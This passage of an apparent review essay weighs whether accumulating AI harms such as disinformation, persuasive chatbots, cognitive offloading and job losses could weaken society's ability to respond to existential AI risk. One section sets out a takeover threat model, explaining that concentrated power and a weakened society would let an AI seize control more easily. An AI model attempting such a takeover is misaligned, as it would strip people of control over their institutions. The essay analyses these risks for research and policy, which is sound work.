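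Rich and powerful people might not notice the harms, or might have little reason to act. If an AI failure closes a public hospital, they can pay for a private one, and a gated community protects them from unrest. They would still have a strong reason to prevent extinction, but they might miss the warnings. A minister who has never suffered from an AI failure may find it hard to believe that a far worse one is coming. If the risk is lock-in, they may also have no reason to act, because they may expect to be in charge.

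Finally, disinformation could make it harder for people to work out what is true, both by giving them false beliefs and by making them distrust accurate reports. An official who has seen a dozen convincing fake recordings of AI accidents has good reason to doubt a real one. Rapid change makes this worse, because what people learned about AI last year may no longer be true. If they also rely on separate sources that contradict each other, they will find it harder to agree on the facts.

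Someone can accept all four mechanisms without believing that AI harms will add up to a catastrophe. But the mechanisms concern a society's general capacity to respond to problems, which may differ from its capacity to deal with advanced AI. A country too divided to reform its pensions might still sign a treaty on superintelligence, if that required only a few dozen officials.

### From polycrisis to catastrophe

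Bales describes three main ways the interacting harms could lead to an existential catastrophe. First, power could become extremely concentrated, as the people with the best AI gained wealth, weapons and surveillance tools, and institutions had become too weak to restrain them. Second, humans could gradually lose control by handing over decisions to AI because their competitors did. These systems might pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as economic output, at the expense of people's wellbeing. Third, AI systems could deliberately seize control.

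This last possibility is closest to the response-capacity argument. Sceptics doubt that AI will be capable enough to take over or want power enough to try, and they expect people to resist successfully. Bales replies that these doubts are more convincing for today's society than for one in polycrisis. If a few powerful people had given AI systems control of their companies and armies, the systems would already have much of what they would otherwise need to seize. Concentrated power may also be easier to capture because a single strike can be enough, which Bales cites as one explanation of why the Spanish conquered large parts of South America more easily than North America. An AI could therefore succeed with less ability, and because an attempt would be less risky, it might try even if it cared less about power.

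A society in polycrisis would also be less likely to recognise an attempted takeover, agree that it had to act, and coordinate its defence. Only this part of the argument is about response capacity, but the risk of takeover is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. If those chances are 10 and 20 per cent, the risk is 2 per cent. If polycrisis raised them to 15 and 40 per cent, the risk would triple to 6 per cent. Bales admits that polycrisis might instead make people more wary of AI. He doubts that this would make up for the lost capacity, but his only evidence is the mechanisms by which capacity is lost.

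Bales aims only to show that his three claims are plausible, but plausible claims can be unlikely to all be true. If HARMS had a 50% chance of being true, and each later claim had a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all three being true would be one in eight.

CATASTROPHE is also weaker than premise (3), the claim that the loss of capacity affects whether the catastrophe happens. In a footnote, Bales considers requiring that the catastrophe would not have happened without the interactions, but he keeps the weaker claim. If the harms interacted badly but takeover would have happened anyway, CATASTROPHE could still be true, but this would not support premise (3).

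### Collapse without a takeover

Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, the weakened society could collapse without any AI seizing power. She contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which the danger is an abrupt event such as a takeover by superintelligence. To explain how smaller disruptions could be equally final, she uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of something like a power grid or financial market affect each other.

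The process has four stages. It begins with a perturbation, such as a trading error. The error then propagates, as when automated traders react to it. Next comes a cascade, in which each failure overloads other parts of the system and causes more failures. Finally, the system may cross a critical threshold and change abruptly. On the decisive hypothesis, a single superintelligence drives the whole process and can reach every part of society. On the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems each disrupt some part of society, and the disruptions combine and amplify each other.

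Kasirzadeh illustrates the process with a scenario called the "perfect storm MISTER", set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of global wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

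In this scenario, the world's capacity to respond fails when it is needed. But the attack would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it is unclear how much the earlier harms contributed. A better test would imagine the same attack on a world with trusted governments and little unemployment. If that world restored its electricity within weeks while the world of 2040 went to war, the accumulated harms would explain the difference. Such a difference is plausible, but the scenario does not show that it would occur.

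It is even harder to show that the collapse would be permanent. Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as Covid did. Interconnection explains why a collapse might spread everywhere, but not why the survivors could not rebuild over the next thousand years, and the world did recover from Covid. The response-capacity argument avoids this problem because the weakness only has to last until another existential danger arrives.

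### Would anyone notice in time?

Kasirzadeh leaves it to later research to determine how much disruption would cross the threshold. She responds to the objection that her model is too complex to be useful by saying that society is complex, and that people should monitor how harms accumulate and build simulations to test the hypothesis. Until somebody does this, the hypothesis is hard to check, because a society that has just survived a shock might be resilient or might collapse at the next one.

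The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses the example of banks to question the hope that an accident will persuade people to ban dangerous AI. She is replying to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who think an accident is more likely than careful reflection to lead to a ban. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its difficulties did not lead to stricter rules. The system could absorb shocks until reserves fell below a tipping point. If AI weakened institutions in the same way, early accidents might do too little visible damage to prompt reform, and the first one to shock everybody might come too late.

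For this reason, Vredenburgh recommends testing society's vulnerability before an accident happens. After the financial crisis, central banks used stress tests more, to estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. She wants researchers to develop similar methods for AI. A government might rehearse a week in which fake orders circulate in the prime minister's voice while hackers have disabled the emergency phone network. Repeating the exercise every year would show whether response capacity was falling.

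Careful reflection could also miss gradual damage. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, people should avoid policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. As Vredenburgh points out, which policies this rules out depends on how many decisions people consider together. Suppose each of a hundred new AI systems independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one will is about 9.5 per cent. A regulator who refused any risk above 1 per cent would reject the hundred systems as a group but approve each one separately.

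### Losing influence while institutions thrive

In the scenarios so far, AI harms make institutions work badly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose the ability to respond even if institutions worked better than ever.

Kulveit and colleagues first claim that economies, states and cultures are "fairly aligned", meaning that they broadly produce what people want. Voting and consumer choice help keep them that way, but Kulveit and colleagues think these systems' dependence on people may matter more. In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of economic output for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials, and soldiers who might refuse an order. Even a destructive ideology needs living followers to spread it. If AI took over all these roles, people might keep the vote, but the government would have less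 reason to care what they wanted. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes already tend to depend less on their citizens.

Protecting people's incomes might weaken them politically. If automation left most people without wages, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend for money on a state that no longer needed their taxes, which would further weaken their political position.

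Bales's loss of control resembles this process, but gradual disempowerment doesn't require a crisis. The economy could grow and crime could fall, and governments could use AI to respond to emergencies faster than ever. Response capacity might therefore increase while ordinary people lost any say in how it was used. That might matter little for preventing extinction, but people outside the controlling group could hardly prevent a bad lock-in if the group needed neither their labour nor their taxes and had replaced its soldiers with machines. (If the process went far enough, the loss of influence would itself be an existential catastrophe, and no longer an intermediate harm.)

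Kulveit and colleagues start from institutions that work tolerably well, though they don't claim that societies satisfy everyone's preferences today. That may be too optimistic. Poor schooling, for example, or media companies that earn more from outrage than from accuracy may have weakened public reasoning and institutions before people handed many decisions to AI. People who struggle to judge a complicated question and distrust the officials who are supposed to answer it have more reason to leave it to a machine. The decline would then be both a cause and a result of relying on AI.

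A society's starting capacity also affects how much intermediate harms matter. Suppose, on an invented scale, that a society needs a capacity of 60 to stop a dangerous AI project, and that AI harms reduce its capacity by 30. A society that starts at 100 falls to 70 and still succeeds, while one that starts at 80 falls to 50 and fails. Preventing the harms would change the outcome only in the second society. Better schools could also change that outcome if they raised its capacity by 10 points in time.

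The benefits of AI, which Bales mostly leaves out, could also decide the outcome. If AI tools that detect fakes and help officials coordinate added 20 points to the second society, it would finish at 70 and succeed despite the harms. Premise (2) would still hold, because the harms would have reduced the society's capacity by 30. But premise (3) would fail, because that reduction would not have affected whether the catastrophe happened.

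## Is AI damaging shared knowledge and public reasoning?

Bales suggested that AI could make it harder for people to work out what is true. This is easier to test than most of premise (2), because researchers can give people an AI system and measure what they believe afterwards.

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI might damage shared knowledge and public reasoning. Its thirty authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, and Kasirzadeh. They define epistemic risks as risks to people's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs, reason well and keep their sources of information healthy. AI could reduce this capacity by persuading and manipulating people, or by doing so much of their thinking for them (cognitive offloading) that they lose the ability to do it themselves. People and AI systems could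 also learn from each other's output in a feedback loop that narrows the range of ideas both draw on.

Yang and colleagues expect these mechanisms to amplify each other. They also think AI could improve collective reasoning to an unprecedented degree, though not by default. They conclude that humanity's ability to deal with AI and other risks may depend on how well its institutions withstand such damage, a conclusion close to the response-capacity argument.

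### How persuasive is AI?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models. They instructed the models to argue for a particular position and asked participants to rate their agreement with it out of 100 before and after the conversation. The average conversation raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have raised it by 15.9 points.

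Using personal information to tailor arguments to each listener, which many people fear AI will do, added less than half a point to the persuasive effect on average. Telling models to provide facts and evidence raised the effect more, from 8.3 points to 10.6, but also made them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time under this instruction and 78 per cent of the time under others. The errors themselves didn't seem to help, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive.

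*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared newer models with human persuaders. The table shows how many points each group moved opinion, relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
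| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers gave the debaters, four of whom were world champions, many advantages. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

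AI seems to have won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that the other side had lied was almost unrelated to how much it got wrong (the correlation was 0.05).

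This last result matters more to premise (2) than the size of the effect. If people were persuaded only by accurate claims, persuasive AI would leave them better informed. Suppose someone finds 80 per cent of arguments for true claims convincing, and 20 per cent of those for false claims. If a claim is as likely to be true as false, hearing a convincing argument for it raises the probability that it is true from 50 to 80 per cent. But if AI makes the arguments for false claims just as convincing, the probability stays at 50 per cent, and hearing a convincing argument no longer helps the person judge whether the claim is true. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* warns of this kind of loss, assuming that future AI will be far more persuasive than people and not reliably truthful.

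However, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the effect of human persuaders. Even 1.9 points could decide a close referendum, and people who use chatbots every day may have hundreds of such conversations. But the participants were paid and talked about politics for a median of 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this level of engagement would be hard to reproduce among ordinary voters, many of whom would prefer to spend their time on other things.

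AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. In a further experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6p, and AI increased it by 21.3p. About four and a half months later, participants made a new decision about donating, and neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on it.

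### Can AI correct false beliefs?

The same ability can improve what people believe. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction persisted two months later. This surprised many psychologists, who had thought people hold such beliefs to satisfy emotional needs and so rarely give them up because of evidence.

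*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested an AI instructed to argue for a conspiracy theory rather than against it. Participants rated their belief before the conversation, after it, and again once the researchers had told them the truth. The AI increased belief about as effectively as a debunking AI reduced it, but it was much less effective when told to use only accurate information. One experiment also asked people to write a social media post before and after the conversation and say how likely they would be to share it, which begins to measure how a private belief might reach others.

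So true claims have an advantage in these conversations mainly when someone requires the AI to be accurate. Developers and the people who deploy their systems have more control over that than the audience does.

Debunking conversations, like AI's other benefits, do not weaken premise (2), but they could undermine premise (3) if enough of them kept a society able to respond despite the harms.

### Thinking less

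Cognitive offloading, such as writing a shopping list instead of memorizing it, is often sensible. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, are concerned with people who let an AI form and maintain their beliefs, which then affects what they do and what else they believe. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "Epistemia" when people accept an answer because it sounds plausible, without evaluating it.

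TecnoAndroid's *Epistemia, dalla Treccani all’Europa* (2026) describes five experiments with over three thousand people, conducted with Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro. Participants answered hard questions and could always say they didn't know. Some saw a deliberately wrong suggestion from an AI. According to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *دراسة*, a newspaper report on what appears to be the same research, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44 per cent to 3 with AI advice, accuracy fell from 27 per cent to 9, and confidence rose from 30 per cent to 76.

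Accuracy fell partly because the researchers chose questions that the AI gets wrong. If they had chosen questions it gets right, accuracy would presumably have risen. The drop in "I don't know" answers is more worrying, because an official who can't judge whether an AI system is safe needs to recognize that and ask someone who can.

These experiments measured how people answer while AI is helping them. Testing whether people lose skills requires taking the AI away. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment that did this with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 per cent worse than them on a later exam without AI. A second version of the chatbot, which gave hints designed by teachers,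 largely avoided the loss. Offloading work to AI can therefore reduce learning, but the effect depends on the tool's design, and a few maths lessons are poor evidence about adults' political judgement.

### When good advice erodes what everyone knows

If many people learn less, a society may end up knowing less. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how this could happen even when AI gives excellent advice.

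In their model, a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is useful to everyone, such as how shares and bonds work. Specific knowledge is about one person's situation, such as how much money she can afford to lose. People acquire both through the same effort, and some of what they learn becomes available to others. When AI gives them good advice about their own situations, they make less effort. This is sensible for each person because their own decisions improve at first, but they don't take into account that their effort also added to what everyone else knew.

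Suppose a hundred investors each add one unit a year to a community's general knowledge, and a tenth of that knowledge goes out of date each year. The stock holds steady at 1,000 units. If AI advice leads forty of them to stop learning, the other sixty can maintain only 600. In the model, learning is also less rewarding when general knowledge is scarce, because people need that knowledge to make sense of their own situations. More people then stop learning, which shrinks the stock further, and it may eventually fall to zero.

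More accurate advice can make this worse. In the model, once advice is accurate enough and people respond strongly enough by making less effort, general knowledge collapses however much there was at first. Acemoglu and colleagues show that regulators could prevent this by limiting the precision of the advice, though a rule that deliberately gave patients worse medical advice would be hard to defend. Better ways of pooling what people learn would also help, and in the model they have no such drawback.

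A collapse is possible in the model, but the evidence for its early stages is indirect. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, because people were asking AI instead. Other research found that people read and wrote fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. These findings fit the model, but the questions programmers stopped asking may have been mostly routine ones that someone had already answered. AI could also add to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues find that if it does so without fully replacing human effort, general knowledge can still fall sharply, but not to zero.

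### Feedback loops

If each new AI learns from articles that journalists drafted with the previous one, phrases and opinions that were slightly more common in the original human articles could become much more common after several rounds. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9 per cent of recent American news articles. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) mentions research in which language models asked for prominent figures in various fields kept naming the same few people, whatever the language of the question.

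More similar opinions could make it easier to agree on a response to AI risk, but harder to recognise the danger correctly. Suppose a government has five advisers who each judge a system's safety correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 94 per cent of the time. If all five repeat what the same AI tells them, they will always agree, even when it is wrong, and they will be right only as often as it is. An AI that was right 90 per cent of the time would be more accurate than any single adviser but less accurate than the majority of five independent advisers.

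Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a different threat to agreement. People who want different things can often support the same vague phrase, but their coalition may break up if they have to define it. A treaty against AI systems that pose "unacceptable risk" might attract governments that would never agree on a list of such systems. If their officials asked AI what the phrase meant and all got the same precise answer, some governments might refuse to sign. If they got different answers, the governments might sign and later accuse each other of cheating. This is a conceptual argument, and vagueness also has a drawback, because inspectors can't enforce a limit that nobody has defined.

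### When checking cannot keep up

AI can write a plausible report of a laboratory accident in seconds, but someone still has to contact the laboratory to check it. Singh's *Epistemic Destabilization* uses the term "epistemic inflation" for a supply of claims that exceeds the capacity to verify them.

AI-generated falsehoods can damage a society even if nobody believes them. Suppose a regulator can check fifty reports of AI accidents a week and receives forty, of which four are genuine. It will find all four. If pranksters and lobbyists use AI tools to send another 460, the regulator can check only a tenth of the reports. Choosing at random, it would expect to find one genuine report every two or three weeks, although four arrive every week.

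In practice it would not choose at random, but might start with reports from engineers it knew or use AI to sort them. That would help, but an unknown junior employee with a real warning might still wait for months. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists an "epistemic flood" among the threats to how institutions listen to the public, because AI makes it so much easier to take part. Grey and Segerie expect fact-checking and peer review to fall behind for similar reasons. They also describe "epistemic learned helplessness", in which people find it so hard to tell true from false that they stop trying.

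The problem is worse in some fields than in others. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models, far more than mathematicians could quickly read. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. A computer can't confirm in the same way that an accident happened, but people may still check claims themselves if they have a strong enough reason. In 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had prepared with AI, after lawyers in the cases noticed errors such as invented quotations. Courts have opposing lawyers who gain from finding each other's mistakes, but most institutions have no one in a similar role.

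Cooperation also often requires people to know what others know. In the trust dilemma between two states, restraint was the better choice only if a state thought its rival at least two-thirds likely to hold back. Suppose both governments have seen convincing evidence that a system is dangerous, and each would hold back if it were sure the other was convinced too. So many fakes are circulating that each sees only a 60 per cent chance that the other is convinced. This is below the two-thirds threshold, so both race even though both know the system is dangerous. Each needed evidence that it knew the other would accept, such as a report by inspectors they had both appointed.

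Governments can arrange this in private, but citizens resisting a seizure of power have fewer private channels. A soldier who thinks an order is illegal may refuse it only if he expects others to refuse, and that is harder to expect if he can't trust reports of what they are doing.

### The liar's dividend

Fakes can also help people deny things that really happened, an effect called the liar's dividend. If an AI company's engineers were secretly recorded discussing a dangerous test, the company could claim the recording was AI-generated.

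The public might be reasonable to believe someone who dismisses a genuine recording as fake. If ten genuine recordings and one fake circulate in a year, and nobody can tell them apart, each has a 91 per cent chance of being genuine. With ninety fakes, the chance is 10 per cent. People who then ignored every recording would usually be right, but they would miss all ten real scandals.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments, with over 15,000 American adults, on whether such denials work. Participants learned of real scandals involving politicians, and some also saw the politician falsely dismiss the story as misinformation. The denial increased support for the politician when participants had only read about the scandal, but there was little sign that it worked when they had seen it on video. The video result is reassuring, but it may no longer hold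 because the experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available.

Reactions to a fake recording of General al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, suggest that people may not rely much on technical signs of forgery. In March 2024, the Israeli news presenter Jonny Gould shared what he said was a conversation between al-Burhan and one of his officers, and accused al-Burhan of organising an attack on civilians. Investigators found that the recording was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed the comments on Gould's post and found that only 10.3 per cent mentioned AI. Most people who distrusted the recording did so because its story conflicted with their politics. Some thought it was real but still rejected Gould's account of it.

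These people were right to distrust the recording, but largely for reasons that would have led them to reject a genuine one too. Once AI fakes are common, people who judge evidence by who shares it and whose side it helps have an excuse to dismiss whatever they dislike. People dismissed evidence this way before AI, so the comments can't show how much AI has added to the problem.

### Are the fears exaggerated?

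Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that AI would do little to worsen misinformation. Most people see little of it because they don't look for it, and they won't have more time to read it if more is produced. Propagandists could already write convincing lies without AI, and had little reason to think that tailoring those lies to individuals would make much difference.

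Later evidence supports much of this. In *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025), participants trusted fake news articles written by AI about as much as those written by humans, except that they trusted the AI articles more when the articles opposed vaccines. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring messages to individuals made them very little more persuasive. In their 2026 paper, they say that in mass persuasion the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

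AI fakes were probably not a major new influence on the 2024 elections, though many had predicted more dramatic effects. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world. Half were not meant to deceive anyone, such as when a candidate used AI to translate a speech. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. This doesn't show that AI changed no votes, because the collection leaves out any uses that nobody noticed.

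The findings may not apply to later elections, since most of the 2024 cases were images, videos and recordings rather than conversations. In the 2025 experiments, conversing with an AI was between 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a message written by the same AI. Hackenburg and colleagues write that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly now use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. No comparable study has measured the effect of those conversations in a real election.

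Simon and colleagues' argument is strongest against the claim that AI will make people believe falsehoods. It does less to answer the verification problem, because a regulator can be overwhelmed by reports that the public never reads, and it can't ignore them the way a voter ignores a political advert. Their argument also doesn't cover cognitive offloading, which can happen even when everything the AI says is true.

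### The missing step

Almost all of these experiments measured individuals. They provide good evidence that AI can change people's opinions for a while, and some evidence that it can make them overconfident or reduce what they learn. But response capacity belongs to groups and institutions, and it may not change in the same way.

If two parties use equally persuasive AI on the same voters, each voter hears more arguments, but the effects roughly cancel out and the election result does not change. A country could also become less well informed but remain just as able to stop a dangerous project, if the officials in charge were not among those misled. But if the only people misled were the three inspectors responsible for the project, nobody would stop it, even though a national survey would find no change in what people believed.

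Researchers could test groups directly by asking two hundred committees of ten people to each supervise an imaginary AI laboratory. Half the committees would receive a mixture of genuine evidence and AI fakes, and the rest only genuine evidence. The researchers could record whether each committee recognised a real warning, how long it took to agree on a response, whether it carried the response out, and whether it kept to it a month later. They could also ask members what they thought the others knew, to find out whether fakes damage common knowledge even when most people's own beliefs are correct. Some committees should have AI tools that help them check claims, since real committees will have them.

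Institutions need a different test. With a regulator's consent, researchers could send it accident reports they knew were true or false, and count how many of the true ones it recognised within a week. This would be a version of the stress tests Vredenburgh recommends. If that count fell from one year to the next while the number of reports rose, it would be direct evidence of lost capacity. Publishing how long agencies take to verify urgent claims would be cheaper, though budget cuts can also cause delays.

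AI's effect on a whole country is harder to isolate. Researchers could compare places where people started using AI at different times, but these places also differ in wealth and education. Italy's block of ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023 is useful for studying how programmers work without it, but the block was far too short to reveal a change in public trust.

These tests should also include the people who would have to respond. Officials and inspectors may be harder to fool than the paid volunteers in most experiments, or they may just be more confident.

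How much even a clear loss of capacity matters would depend on how much time people have to act. If fakes doubled the time a committee took to stop a dangerous project from two weeks to four, the committee would still act in time with two months' warning, but would be too late with three weeks'.

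## Do job losses, inequality and corporate power make agreement harder?

Unemployment, inequality and corporate power could reduce response capacity even when people agree about the facts, because these harms change what people want from politics and who can block a decision. This supports premise (2) only if AI causes the harms and they make it harder to agree or act.

### Is AI taking people's jobs?

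AI has not caused mass unemployment so far, at least in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, at the same firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how far language models could do their tasks. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, it grew by about 4 per cent.

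Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment of young people in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 per cent. Older workers had no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

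Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all this. When they controlled for other features of the occupations, the gap between young workers in the most and least exposed fifths shrank by varying amounts.

| What they held constant | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
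| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

The last estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. AI could still be contributing to the gap, because it may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn in college, in which case holding education constant would remove part of AI's own effect. But exposed and unexposed jobs also diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed, and the recent gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records.

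### The dispute over remote work

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work explains more of the decline in junior hiring than AI does. Managers find it harder to supervise and train a beginner who works from home, so firms with remote staff have a reason to prefer experienced people. The jobs people can do from home are also largely the jobs AI can help with. Software developers, for example, rank near the top on both measures, and janitors rank near the bottom. Researchers who considered only AI could therefore mistake an effect of remote work for an effect of AI.

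Lambert and Schindler separated the effects of AI and remote work using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. High exposure to either, considered alone, predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms that had actually offered remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors.

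The timing supports them too. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* reports that the junior share of new hires in all four countries was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. Temple University (2026) describes a similar result from the economist Joshua Mask, who found that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earn less than others, but found no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

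This doesn't settle the matter, because when Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work in the comparison above, the gap shrank by less than 3 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also measured the number of young employees, while Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of new hires. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, but the gap in the payroll records kept widening until June 2026. Remote work also doesn't obviously explain why the falls were largest where AI replaces people's tasks. Lambert and Schindler say they have not ruled out strong effects of AI on jobs. They also cite Danish research by Humlum and Vestergaard, who linked surveys of AI use to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

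AI may well have made it harder for some young people to start a career. That harm is much smaller than the one in Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which automation eliminates almost 40 per cent of jobs. If remote work is the main cause of the loss of entry-level jobs, restricting AI would not bring them back, so step (4) of the argument would fail for this harm.

Voters may still react to AI, because they respond to whatever they think took their jobs, and they can be wrong about the cause. *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) cites evidence that people respond to job losses by asking for protection from foreign trade even when technology caused the losses.

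### How voters reacted to earlier shocks

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) uses the results of 827 elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014 to compare politics after banking crises with politics after ordinary recessions. In the five years after a financial crisis, the far-right vote rose by 30 per cent on average, which would take a 10 per cent share of the vote to 13 per cent. In Norway, which had a banking crisis in 1987, the right-wing Progress Party's share rose from 3.7 per cent in 1985 to 13 per cent in 1989. The far left made no comparable gain after financial crises.

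A far-right government might be quite able to halt a dangerous AI project, so this finding alone is weak evidence about governments' ability to respond. It is more relevant that, after crises since the Second World War, governments had smaller majorities and were more likely to fall. Strikes, riots and demonstrations also became more common. Parliaments became more fragmented, which Funke and colleagues measured by the chance that two randomly chosen members belong to different parties. In a parliament of 100 members split 60 to 40 between two parties, the chance is 48 per cent, and the larger party can pass a bill to restrict AI without help. With five parties of 20 members each, the chance is 81 per cent, and the bill needs three parties.

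According to Bruegel's *The predictability of political extremism*, Funke and colleagues found that most of these effects had disappeared a decade after the crisis, although the number of parties in parliament stayed higher. The damage therefore supports premise (3) only if the existential danger arrives within a few years of the shock, which is possible if the same advances in AI produce both.

It is less clear that AI would produce this kind of shock. In the study, normal recessions had little or no effect on politics, and even very deep slumps without a banking crash had much weaker effects than financial crises. So the study gives little reason to expect AI-caused unemployment to fragment parliaments. It would be more relevant if banks had lent heavily to AI companies and failed when those companies could not repay.

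Industrial robots are a closer comparison. Anelli and colleagues studied their effect on elections in 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. Something else, such as a declining local industry, might affect both robot adoption and votes, so the researchers estimated each region's exposure from the industries it had before the robots arrived and from how quickly other countries adopted robots, which local conditions could hardly have influenced. The more exposed regions shifted towards nationalist and radical-right parties.

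They later studied individual voters. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, estimated each person's exposure to robots partly from the job that someone like them would probably have had before automation. According to Bocconi University, where they work, a person more exposed than three-quarters of the sample was 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than a person less exposed than three-quarters of it. That is a large difference, since average support for these parties was about 5 per cent. More exposed people were also less satisfied with democracy, and the earlier paper found that they felt less able to influence politics.

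These effects did not require mass unemployment. Anelli and colleagues cite German research which found that new service jobs offset the factory jobs lost to robots, but that fewer factory jobs were open to people entering the labour market. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern in the American payroll records, where total employment kept growing while employers hired fewer young people. So AI could have political effects even without causing widespread job losses.

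However, robots mainly hurt less educated workers in manufacturing regions, whereas the young people who now have trouble finding office jobs often have degrees and live in cities. These young people may turn to the left or stop voting. Workers at risk from automation tend to want more redistribution, which ought to help left-wing parties, but those parties did not gain. Stanig told PsyPost that he and his colleagues suspected the decline of trade unions was part of the reason. If they are right, the same job losses could have quite different political effects in a country with strong unions.

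The move towards nationalism is the evidence here most relevant to extinction, because a party that promises to take back control from global forces may be reluctant to admit the foreign inspectors that an agreement under (1b) would need. But this is an inference from the parties' promises, since Anelli and colleagues measured votes and not what governments did afterwards.

### Trust and Covid

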